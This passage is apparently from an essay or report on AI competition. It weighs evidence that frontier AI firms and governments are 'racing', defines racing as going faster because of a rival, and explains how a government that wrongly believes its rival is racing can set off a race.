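The case for calling it a race is stronger for companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a handful of firms racing outright for market share and investors' money, and thinks regulation could change their incentives. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that slowing down puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. These statements suggest that rivalry affects their choices, but a company also has an interest in blaming competitors for its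 own speed.

In these models, a developer is racing if it would go more slowly without a rival. Spending totals cannot show this, since revenue alone can make investment grow without limit. There is less evidence about governments than about companies, and a mistake about them could be harmful. Where both racing and restraint are equilibria, a government that wrongly believes its rival is racing has reason to start racing, and the rival then has reason to join in.
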